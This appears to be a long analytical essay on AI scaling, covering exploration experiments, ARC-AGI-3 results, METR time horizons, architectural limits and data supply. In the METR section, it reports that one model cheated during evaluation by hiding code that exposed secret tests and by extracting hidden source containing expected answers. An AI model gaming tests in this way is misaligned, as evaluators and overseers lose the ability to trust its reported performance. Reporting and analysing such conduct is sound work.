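In this game, pressing the most likely button is the best way to learn, and these models did it less consistently than people. Greed therefore doesn't explain every failure. As with the knowing-doing gap, a model can have roughly the right beliefs and still fail to choose the action that follows from them. Centaur, a family of models fine-tuned on human behavioural data, didn't solve the problem either and performed near chance.

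The study varied reasoning effort more systematically than model size, and the smaller GPT-5 mini was one of its best performers. The study is more recent than the other bandit-like experiments, but GPT-5 and its variants are more than a year older than the models of late 2026.

### Can training supply the missing skill?

If ordinary training gives models little reason to gather information, a reward for information should help. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, tested this in October 2026 with Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model. Sequential experimental design means choosing each experiment in light of the results so far. Calculating the most informative one at every step is slow, so the researchers trained the model to choose well without the calculation. (This is what "amortizing" refers to.)

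The training task was Twenty Questions with animals. Whenever the model asked a question, GPT-5 estimated how likely each possible answer was for each of 200 animals. A program used these estimates to compute the question's expected information gain, which served as the reward. The model therefore got a reward after every question instead of only at the end of the game, and a lucky early guess earned no more than an unlucky one. Rewarding expected gain worked better than rewarding realised gain when the game used animals, plants or countries, but not when it used celebrities.

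The trained model identified more of the held-out animals within 20 questions than the original did. It also improved on plants, celebrities and countries, none of which had appeared in training. Turning on reasoning in the original model, without this training, lowered its success rate in every category. Training the model to ask questions without reasoning helped with animals but did not reliably help with other categories. The general skill seems to have required both reasoning and training.

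Training also made search during play largely unnecessary. A method that instead had the model estimate information gain as it played took 2,376 seconds per game, compared with 39 for the trained model, and succeeded less often in most categories.

The researchers then trained another copy on medical versions of the game and tested it on MediQ, a simulation in which a model questions a patient before a diagnosis. The model asked five questions, and GPT-5 chose the diagnosis from the answers. On cases excluded from training, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% for skin conditions and from 84.8% to 90.2% for other specialties. These gains are encouraging, but they amount to four more correct diagnoses out of 95 and five more out of 92.

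A model can learn the wrong strategy from a poor training set. The researchers trained one copy of the model on mammals only, although its prompt said the target could be any animal. Asking "Is it a mammal?" earned almost no reward in training because the answer was always yes. On other animals, this copy did worse than the untrained model. Even on mammals, it did worse than a copy trained on a wider range of animals.

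Rewarding a model only for what the next answer reveals can also fail because the best first step may reveal nothing by itself. For example, a medical test may be useful only once the doctor knows the patient's background. In a task built around this problem, a model rewarded for the information gained over two steps learned to ask for the background first, and did far better than one rewarded for a single step. Looking ahead helped less in ordinary Twenty Questions.

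Kriz and colleagues used only one small model, so they can't show whether larger models would need less of this training or gain more from it. But the model got better at gathering information without getting larger, which makes it less likely that small size alone explains weak information gathering.

### Discovering the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests frontier models on something closer to exploring an unfamiliar place. Players get turn-based games with no instructions and have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public before launch, and people can solve all of them. When the test launched in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%.

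The scores then rose quickly. On ARC Prize's standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). GPT-6.2 Astra followed with 70.3%, and with 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

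Part of the jump may come from the scoring, which measures efficiency rather than the share of games completed. As critics noted at the launch, in a discussion that lairv started under the title *ARC-AGI-3*, the score depends on the square of the model's efficiency relative to a human player. If the human needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. Halving the number of actions quadruples the score. A model that starts at 1% would reach 4%, 16%, 64% and then the maximum in four halvings, so steady progress in efficiency could look like a sudden breakthrough.

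This probably isn't the main explanation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a more binary pattern, in which a frontier model that understands a game plays it about as efficiently as a person. Opus 5's lead also came with success in five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. Models seem to have begun to understand many games that they previously didn't, and the scoring then exaggerated the difference.

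ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, because even a model that won might need far more trial and error. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is direct evidence of efficient exploration, because the count includes actions spent finding out what a button does.

Smaller models have not kept up. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.4% and Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's cheaper line, scores 2.8%, although ARC Prize listed them nine days apart. On ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles involve no interaction, the gap is much smaller, at 83.9% against 61.3%. One would expect this difference if exploration depended strongly on scale. But the table doesn't state the setup behind each score, and the two models may differ in training as well as size, so the comparison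 is far from enough to establish a scaling law.

### How the same model scored 63% and 99.9%

The setups differ mainly in what the model retains between requests. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on both setups at six levels of reasoning effort.

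| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model could score nearly full marks with its memory intact, and even its lowest setting then beat the highest setting on the standard harness by 34 points. A reader who saw only the standard column could easily mistake it for a scaling curve for reasoning, with shrinking gains at the top and perhaps a ceiling not far above 63%. Much of the extra reasoning on the standard harness may have gone into reconstructing things the model had already worked out. The adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the runs that succeeded with both setups, which supports this explanation.

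OpenAI had complained about the same problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense its context. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize replied that it uses one plain setup to compare companies fairly. It now publishes both kinds of score.

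The argument resumed when OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra with the higher score. Astra's 99.9% required both the adapted settings and a much better model, since similar settings only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore goes too far in crediting the harness alone. The adapted score is more informative about whether exploration has hit a limit, because it shows what the model can do when it doesn't keep losing its earlier reasoning. The standard score is still useful for measuring how well a model selects what to write down, and Fable 5.2 scores higher on it than GPT-6.2 Astra.

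The rise from under 1% in March shows that the early scores were far below a ceiling, but not that scale was responsible. OpenAI hasn't explained in detail how Astra works, as Marcus (2026) complains in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. Marcus, a long-standing critic of pure scaling, accepts that the model is a real advance and credits its use of symbolic models. While playing, Astra writes compact notes recording objects, rules and plans in a kind of algebra. In a separate setup that let it run code, it also built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. For Marcus, the key open question is how robust this ability is.

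### Games without chance

ARC-AGI-3 lacks the randomness that makes bandits hard. Its games are deterministic, so a button that moves a block once will do so again in the same situation, and a single experiment can show what it does. In the two-armed example, the better arm loses twice in a row 16% of the time, so a player has to keep doubting what it has seen. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that even a greedy player always finds the best arm when rewards contain no noise. A model could therefore score perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 and still show the weak sampling that Guiomar and colleagues found. None of the bandit experiments included a model from the second half of 2026, so they do not show whether the weakness persists in newer models.

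The games also have a fixed goal, and the player can tell when they have reached it. An agent working for a person often has to act while unsure what the person wants, and asking may do less harm than guessing wrong. Mowshowitz judges that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect score, solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted it to do.

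## Has progress on long tasks slowed at the frontier?

The best-known evidence about long tasks is METR's time horizon, which has grown exponentially since 2019. METR's update of 20 November 2026 found that the growth had continued. But METR measures this growth over time, not against compute, and mostly on software tasks with clear criteria for success. The trend can therefore show whether progress has slowed on such tasks, but not whether agents follow a scaling law.

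### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. An agent then attempts each task six times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length. The curve can be written as

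P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which P is one half. This formula is the log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 100%, except that it falls as t grows. With h = 4 hours and β = 1, the agent should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Ord's half-life model fits an exponential to the same kind of data.

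METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. An agent that succeeds is typically several times faster, so an agent with a four-hour horizon does not necessarily work for four hours. The people METR times are also new to the project, so a four-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer four hours, and someone who knew the code might need much less. Doing many short tasks does not give an agent a long horizon. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because many people could divide them up.

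### From seven months to under four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend in *Time Horizon 1.1*, which gives these doubling times.

| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
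|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top-row figures match partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, progress looks faster on the enlarged suite even though the models are mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The measured growth rate therefore depends partly on which tasks are in the suite. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

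*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, was published in November. The suite now includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the results, which say that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Some news coverage makes the doubling time look unchanged. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, but METR's original figure was seven.

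A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than January's 89 days for models since 2024. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the two figures come from different tasks and different models, and the January revision had already moved the estimate for a single period by 20 days. A rough check on individual models gives a similar pace. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in February, and GPT-6 Astra's was a working week, or about 40 hours, when it appeared in September. That is about 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months.

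Human completion times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, recalculated the trend while allowing for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people tried, and tasks whose length METR had to estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

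The slope is more robust than the level. If every task's length is wrong by the same factor, the line moves up or down on a logarithmic axis but its slope stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, it would have recorded those tasks as too short, so the newest models' horizons would be too low and true progress would be faster than the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

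METR considered fitting a logistic curve, which levels off, but rejected it because the horizon had shown no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve also looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. Because the two curves look alike early on, the exponential's good fit to past data is poor evidence that the horizon won't level off.

### Why a trend over time is not a scaling law

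At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon doubles 3.3 times a year, which is tenfold growth. A scaling law would relate that growth to a resource. Suppose the horizon h follows a power law in training compute C, with h ∝ C^a, and compute grows g-fold a year. Then g^a = 10, so

a = 1 / log10(g)

| Growth in compute per year | Implied exponent a |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 |
| 4-fold | 1.7 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 |
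| 30-fold | 0.7 |

These exponents are calculated as if compute produced the whole year's gain, although data, algorithms and harnesses also improved and developers used more RL. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, and better algorithms let developers get the same result with a third as much compute each year. Together, these are equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, so the exponent is 1/log10(12), or 0.93, instead of 1.7. A developer who quadrupled compute without improving the algorithms would then lengthen the horizon 3.6-fold, rather than the tenfold implied by the larger exponent.

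The change in pace is evidence against a simple power law in compute. A doubling every seven months is 3.3-fold growth a year. With compute growing fourfold a year, that implies an exponent of 0.86. At the same exponent, tenfold growth a year would require compute to grow about 15-fold a year. Either developers increased compute that much faster, or something else improved.

RL is an obvious candidate for explaining the faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where RL is easiest to apply because a program can check the answer. It found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, a setup that had not been a focus of RL. This evidence is limited because the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

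Part of the acceleration may also come from the scale used to measure it. On METR's January suite, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of about an hour. Much of that increase fell between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Models could therefore pass through this range with less improvement than the growth in their horizons suggests. But the best models had passed it by early 2025, so this effect can't explain why rapid growth continued afterwards.

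*EdgeBench* reports that the gain from two hours of work doubled about every three months, but this trend has the same drawback as METR's. Both track progress by release date, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of each input went into each model.

### How forecasts based on the trend have fared

In August 2025 the trend looked slow to some people who had expected a jump from RL. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably strong arguments that models might reach eight hours by then, but GPT-5 had reached a little over two. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and noted that large increases in RL had not produced any very large jumps.

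Five months later, forecasters were making the opposite mistake. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a median of 24 because progress might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. In February, METR already estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

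Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, in which Cotra withdrew the forecast, relies little on that number, which had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. It also uses results from individual tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks estimated to be longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Cotra's new guess for the end of 2026 was more than 100 hours.

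A horizon of one working week is already well above the median of Cotra's original forecast and about equal to its 80th percentile. If the horizon was 40 hours in September and doubles every 3.6 months, it would be near 80 hours at the end of December. That would still be below her revised guess, although the new suite differs from the one she had in mind.

Cotra also gave a reason why the horizon might soon grow faster than exponentially. One person has to fix a single bug, because each step depends on the one before, but a team can usually split a project that would take one person a year into smaller jobs. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide up longer ones, they may be able to make progress on projects of almost any length. Their horizon, measured by the time one person would need, could then rise very quickly without a comparable rise in ability. A METR colleague of Cotra's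 suggested instead measuring a task by how long a large team would take. Cotra doubted that dividing projects would work completely, because splitting a six-month project into pieces that need no shared understanding might itself take two months.

Another forecast from early 2026 predicted slower growth. It attributed the fast pace since 2024 to RL and, like Ord, predicted that RL would become too expensive to keep scaling so quickly. The doubling time would then return to about seven months during 2026 and 2027. METR's November figure shows little sign of this so far. The forecast could still be right about 2027, particularly because a doubling time fitted to several years of models responds slowly to a recent change.

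By contrast, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. According to every forecast in the update, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the earliest forecast gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The main evidence for the change is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

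If AI speeds up research, the trend over time can steepen while the relation between compute and ability stays the same. In the example above, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would raise the horizon's growth from tenfold to about 28-fold a year, with compute still growing fourfold. METR has looked for such an effect at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI probably drove much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning.

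### When the tasks run out

By the spring of 2026, METR's old suite was nearly too easy for the best models. To measure an agent's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent mostly completes and some that it mostly fails. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks were rated at eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, while the other 26 lengths were estimates.

In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Choices in the analysis also matter more at long horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that correcting one fitting mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%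 but affected earlier models less, so this kind of error changes the estimated growth rate as well as the horizons themselves.

Cheating then made one model's time horizon almost impossible to estimate. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to hide code that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts.

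| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At 3.6 months per doubling, the frontier would take more than 16 months to improve by that much.

None of the three rules gives the right answer. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the horizon too short. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

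METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge a single model, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, it can't be used as evidence that the trend continued.

### Work that a program can't mark

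METR has always warned that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with full instructions and automatic scoring. In its earlier research, agents did worse when the tasks were messier or when people judged the work as a whole. METR also found that horizons grew exponentially in other fields, but from different starting points, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

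In the November update, METR tested judgement directly. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL is harder to apply to such work because success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

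Epoch AI tests models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and published two rounds of results within a month. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average of 65% on a scoring guide based on the standard expected of employees. Hong reports that in the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Despite this gap, the two newer models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

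The models didn't meet the employee standard on any task, but they could still be improving rapidly, because a model can score well on average and very rarely finish a piece of work. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each with probability 0.82, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 0.98, it would do so 82% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why employers might see little change for a while and then a great deal. In the November round, two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which would make it harder for them to find and fix what was missing.

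Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large and growing. Naam compares figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks inside the companies with horizons extrapolated from METR's trend. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

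METR's warnings give reason to expect a large gap. Company staff know their projects well, so the same work takes them less time than it would take METR's contractors, and the companies' tasks are less tidy. Naam also compares the companies' figures with estimates converted from a benchmark index, which adds more error. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, progress on real work would follow the same exponential, about 18 months behind.

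A growing gap would be more damaging to forecasts, because it would mean that agents are improving more slowly on real work. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. But that period covers only about one doubling on METR's trend, and the mix of tasks that employees give to agents may have changed as the models improved. A longer series on a fixed set of internal tasks would show whether the gap is growing.

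## Which limits would come from the transformer, and which from data, money or feedback?

When agents do badly at work that a program can't grade, the cause could be the transformer or the way developers train it. A limit comes from the transformer only if a different architecture, given the same data, compute and feedback, would get past it. Many of the limits critics attribute to the transformer don't meet this test.

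### A fixed number of steps per token

A transformer passes every token through the same stack of layers, and each layer can work on all the tokens of a text at once. This makes training fast, because many processors can share the work. But a model with 100 layers can do only about 100 steps in sequence before it has to produce its next token.

Some problems seem to need more rounds than that. Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and a model has to name the final order immediately. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that circuits in the class TC0 can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass. These circuits can get wider as the input grows, but not deeper. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Complexity theorists have long believed that TC0 circuits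 can't solve the cup problem for shuffles of every length. If they are right, no single transformer can solve it for every length in one pass.

Limited depth is less of a problem for the cups, because a solver can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A million swaps take only 20 rounds. A 100-layer model may have enough depth for any shuffle it is likely to be given, although it may not learn this method in training. Running an arbitrary computer program is harder, because each step can depend on the one before and nobody knows a general shortcut.

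A transformer that can write intermediate steps before it answers is not restricted to a fixed number of computational steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that if the number of written steps can grow as a power of the input's length, such a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof uses an idealised form of attention (the operation through which each token draws on earlier ones) and a small change to how layers rescale their inputs. It shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't establish that training will find them.

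The apparent limit on ability is therefore largely a matter of cost, since a model may need a million tokens to work through a million steps. An agent can often avoid using so many tokens by writing a program and running it on an ordinary processor.

Changing the network doesn't necessarily help. An LSTM updates its memory at every token, so it can follow the cups in a single pass, but it trains slowly because it has to process its training text one token after another. State-space models, a newer design, avoid this problem, but Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that common versions, including Mamba, have the same TC0 limit as transformers.

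### The cost of a long context

A transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so ten times the context requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. In the 2020 formula of Kaplan and colleagues, attention takes as much computation as the rest of the network once the context is about 12 times the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. Chinchilla had a width of 8,192, so a model that wide would reach this point at about 98,000 tokens. At a million tokens, attention would take about ten times as much computation as everything else.

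This limit does come from the transformer, because other networks can avoid it. Some compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of computation. But a fixed memory can't store an unlimited text exactly. An agent that relied on one might lose a line of an error log that it needed two hours later.

Several developers therefore combine the designs. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, pair each full-attention layer with about three layers that need less compute. If those layers need little compute, attention at a million tokens takes about 2.5 times as much compute as the rest of the network, down from ten times. Attention compute still grows with the square of the context length, but it starts to dominate only at much longer contexts.

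Harnesses also save computation by summarising old work and deleting the original. Losing the original can hurt performance more than the architecture does, as happened when GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3 without its earlier reasoning.

### Weights that don't change during a task

Developers usually freeze a model's weights after training. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, believes this prevents language models from producing truly new ideas on their own. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, he compares a language model to a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but always has some holes. He thinks people avoid such holes by continually revising their concepts, and he wants to combine language models with symbolic procedures that can do the same.

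Developers choose to freeze a transformer's weights, and freezing any other network would cause the same problem. They could keep training a transformer while it works, but this is hard to do safely because training on one task can erase skills needed for others.

An agent with frozen weights can still learn within a task by using its context and files, which may be why continuous runs beat fresh starts in *EdgeBench*. Carrying experience from one task to the next is harder. The agent would have to reread its notes each time, which a person who has worked at a company for a year doesn't need to do.

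The claim about new ideas is difficult to test. Unreasonable Labs demonstrated a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists had already been publishing on such structures for decades. Mathematics provides better evidence against Cao's claim. OpenAI reports that one of its models began producing groundbreaking mathematical results, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If those results don't count as new ideas, Cao needs to define the term in a way that excludes them and explain why.

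### A proven ceiling on reliability?

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a ceiling that no model can exceed. Let X be the prompt and Y the right output. The ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about Y that X can resolve:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output, measured in bits, where each bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the options. I(X;Y) is the number of those bits the prompt provides. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book "the usual hotel", which could equally be any of four. The uncertainty is 2 bits. If the prompt names a city with only two of them, it provides 1 of the 2 bits, so R* is 0.5.

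The proof assumes that the model receives only the prompt and not the missing context, which here is the traveller's habits. The model's output then can't contain more information about the right answer than the prompt did. The argument also applies to any other kind of network, and to a human assistant given only the same message.

R* is also not a success rate. Suppose the prompt instead makes one of the four hotels 90% likely and the other three equally likely. An agent that always books the likeliest hotel is right 90% of the time, but R* is 0.69.

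Tools remove this ceiling when the missing information exists somewhere. An agent that looks up past bookings adds them to X, which raises R* to 1. Majumdar accepts this and divides the gap below 1 into a resolvable part and a subjective part. More context can close the resolvable part, as when a doctor orders another test. The subjective part remains in tasks such as creative writing, which have no single right answer.

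A second result concerns models that write one token after another. It assumes that similar beginnings lead to similar continuations, with similarity defined to suit the task, so that a paraphrase need not count as an error. If each of L steps has a chance ε of departing from the target, the chance of failure is at least

1 − e^(−εL)

As printed, the paper's condition is an error of at most ε, but a perfect model meets that condition and never fails, so the bound doesn't follow. It does follow if the error is at least ε and the model can't recover, as LeCun's argument about compounding errors assumes.

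Agents can often recover from mistakes. Majumdar agrees that checks along the way slow the decay, but expects them to help more with code than with poetry. Most dependencies in code are local, so a check can find a mistake soon after it happens. The quality of a line of poetry may depend on lines the model hasn't written yet.

To support the theory, Majumdar examined benchmarks on which the leading models score nearly the same. The top scores were almost perfect on the mathematics benchmarks in this group but well below the maximum on most of the writing benchmarks. This fits the theory, but models could also score similarly because their developers trained them in similar ways.

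The paper concludes that scaling will plateau without breakthroughs in architecture and other areas, but its own results give little support for this. The ceiling is the same for every architecture, and in the scaling law Majumdar derives, the architecture affects how quickly the loss falls as models grow but not the floor it approaches.

### The network or what it learns from

LeCun left Meta in 2025 after saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." His start-up, AMI Labs, is working on world models, which predict the consequences of actions. Its approach builds on JEPA, a method that trains a network to predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. The idea is that an agent with a good model of cause and effect could simulate a plan before acting.

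The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary language models learn such a model of the world. In one study, a small GPT trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal picture of the board and used it to play. In another, a network learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but its internal map contained impossible routes. An agent with a map like that might fail when a road closed.

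Even if LeCun is right, the limit would not necessarily come from the transformer. He mainly objects to training a network to predict raw words and pixels. V-JEPA 2, the version of JEPA that Meta used to control a robot, is built from transformers.

Others object that AI needs far more experience than people do. Transformer's writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the cars have had over 100,000 times as much practice on real roads alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a new driver has already spent about 16 years learning how objects and people move. Waymo's system also isn't a language model, so the need for so much practice isn't specific to language models.

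The alternatives also face data shortages. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. Improving them will take far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is scarcer than text. Start-ups now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

### How long will the text last?

*AI Goes Mainstream*, the 2026 report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), concludes that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is running into limits on data and compute. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists this first among the report's 12 conclusions. Any network that learns from text would face the same shortage of data.

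Figures from Epoch AI allow a rough estimate of how close it might be. In early November 2026, the largest known AI data centre had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Running for 90 days at 40% of its peak speed, it could do about 5 × 10^27 operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that would be enough to train a model with about 6 trillion parameters on about 125 trillion tokens.

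In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the public stock of human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with an uncertainty range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for the benefit of repeating text during training. Because parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, the text needed grows with the square root of compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the text needed would grow about 2.2-fold a year, rising from 125 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in a little over a year.

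This calculation is crude, because no developer has said it will use a whole data centre this way, and developers can also train on private data, images, video and text written by AI. But it shows that the limit is close enough to affect decisions now. Reaching it would not stop progress at once, because larger models could still learn somewhat more from the same text.

Twelve days after the AI100 report, OpenAI's chief scientist published evidence that pretraining had not stalled (Pachocki, 2026). *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of code from the company's own codebase, which it had kept out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now reached about 0.76. If the loss was calculated with natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the right token has risen from 37% to 47% since GPT-3.5.

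Most of the recent improvement came suddenly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a company that doesn't publish its models.

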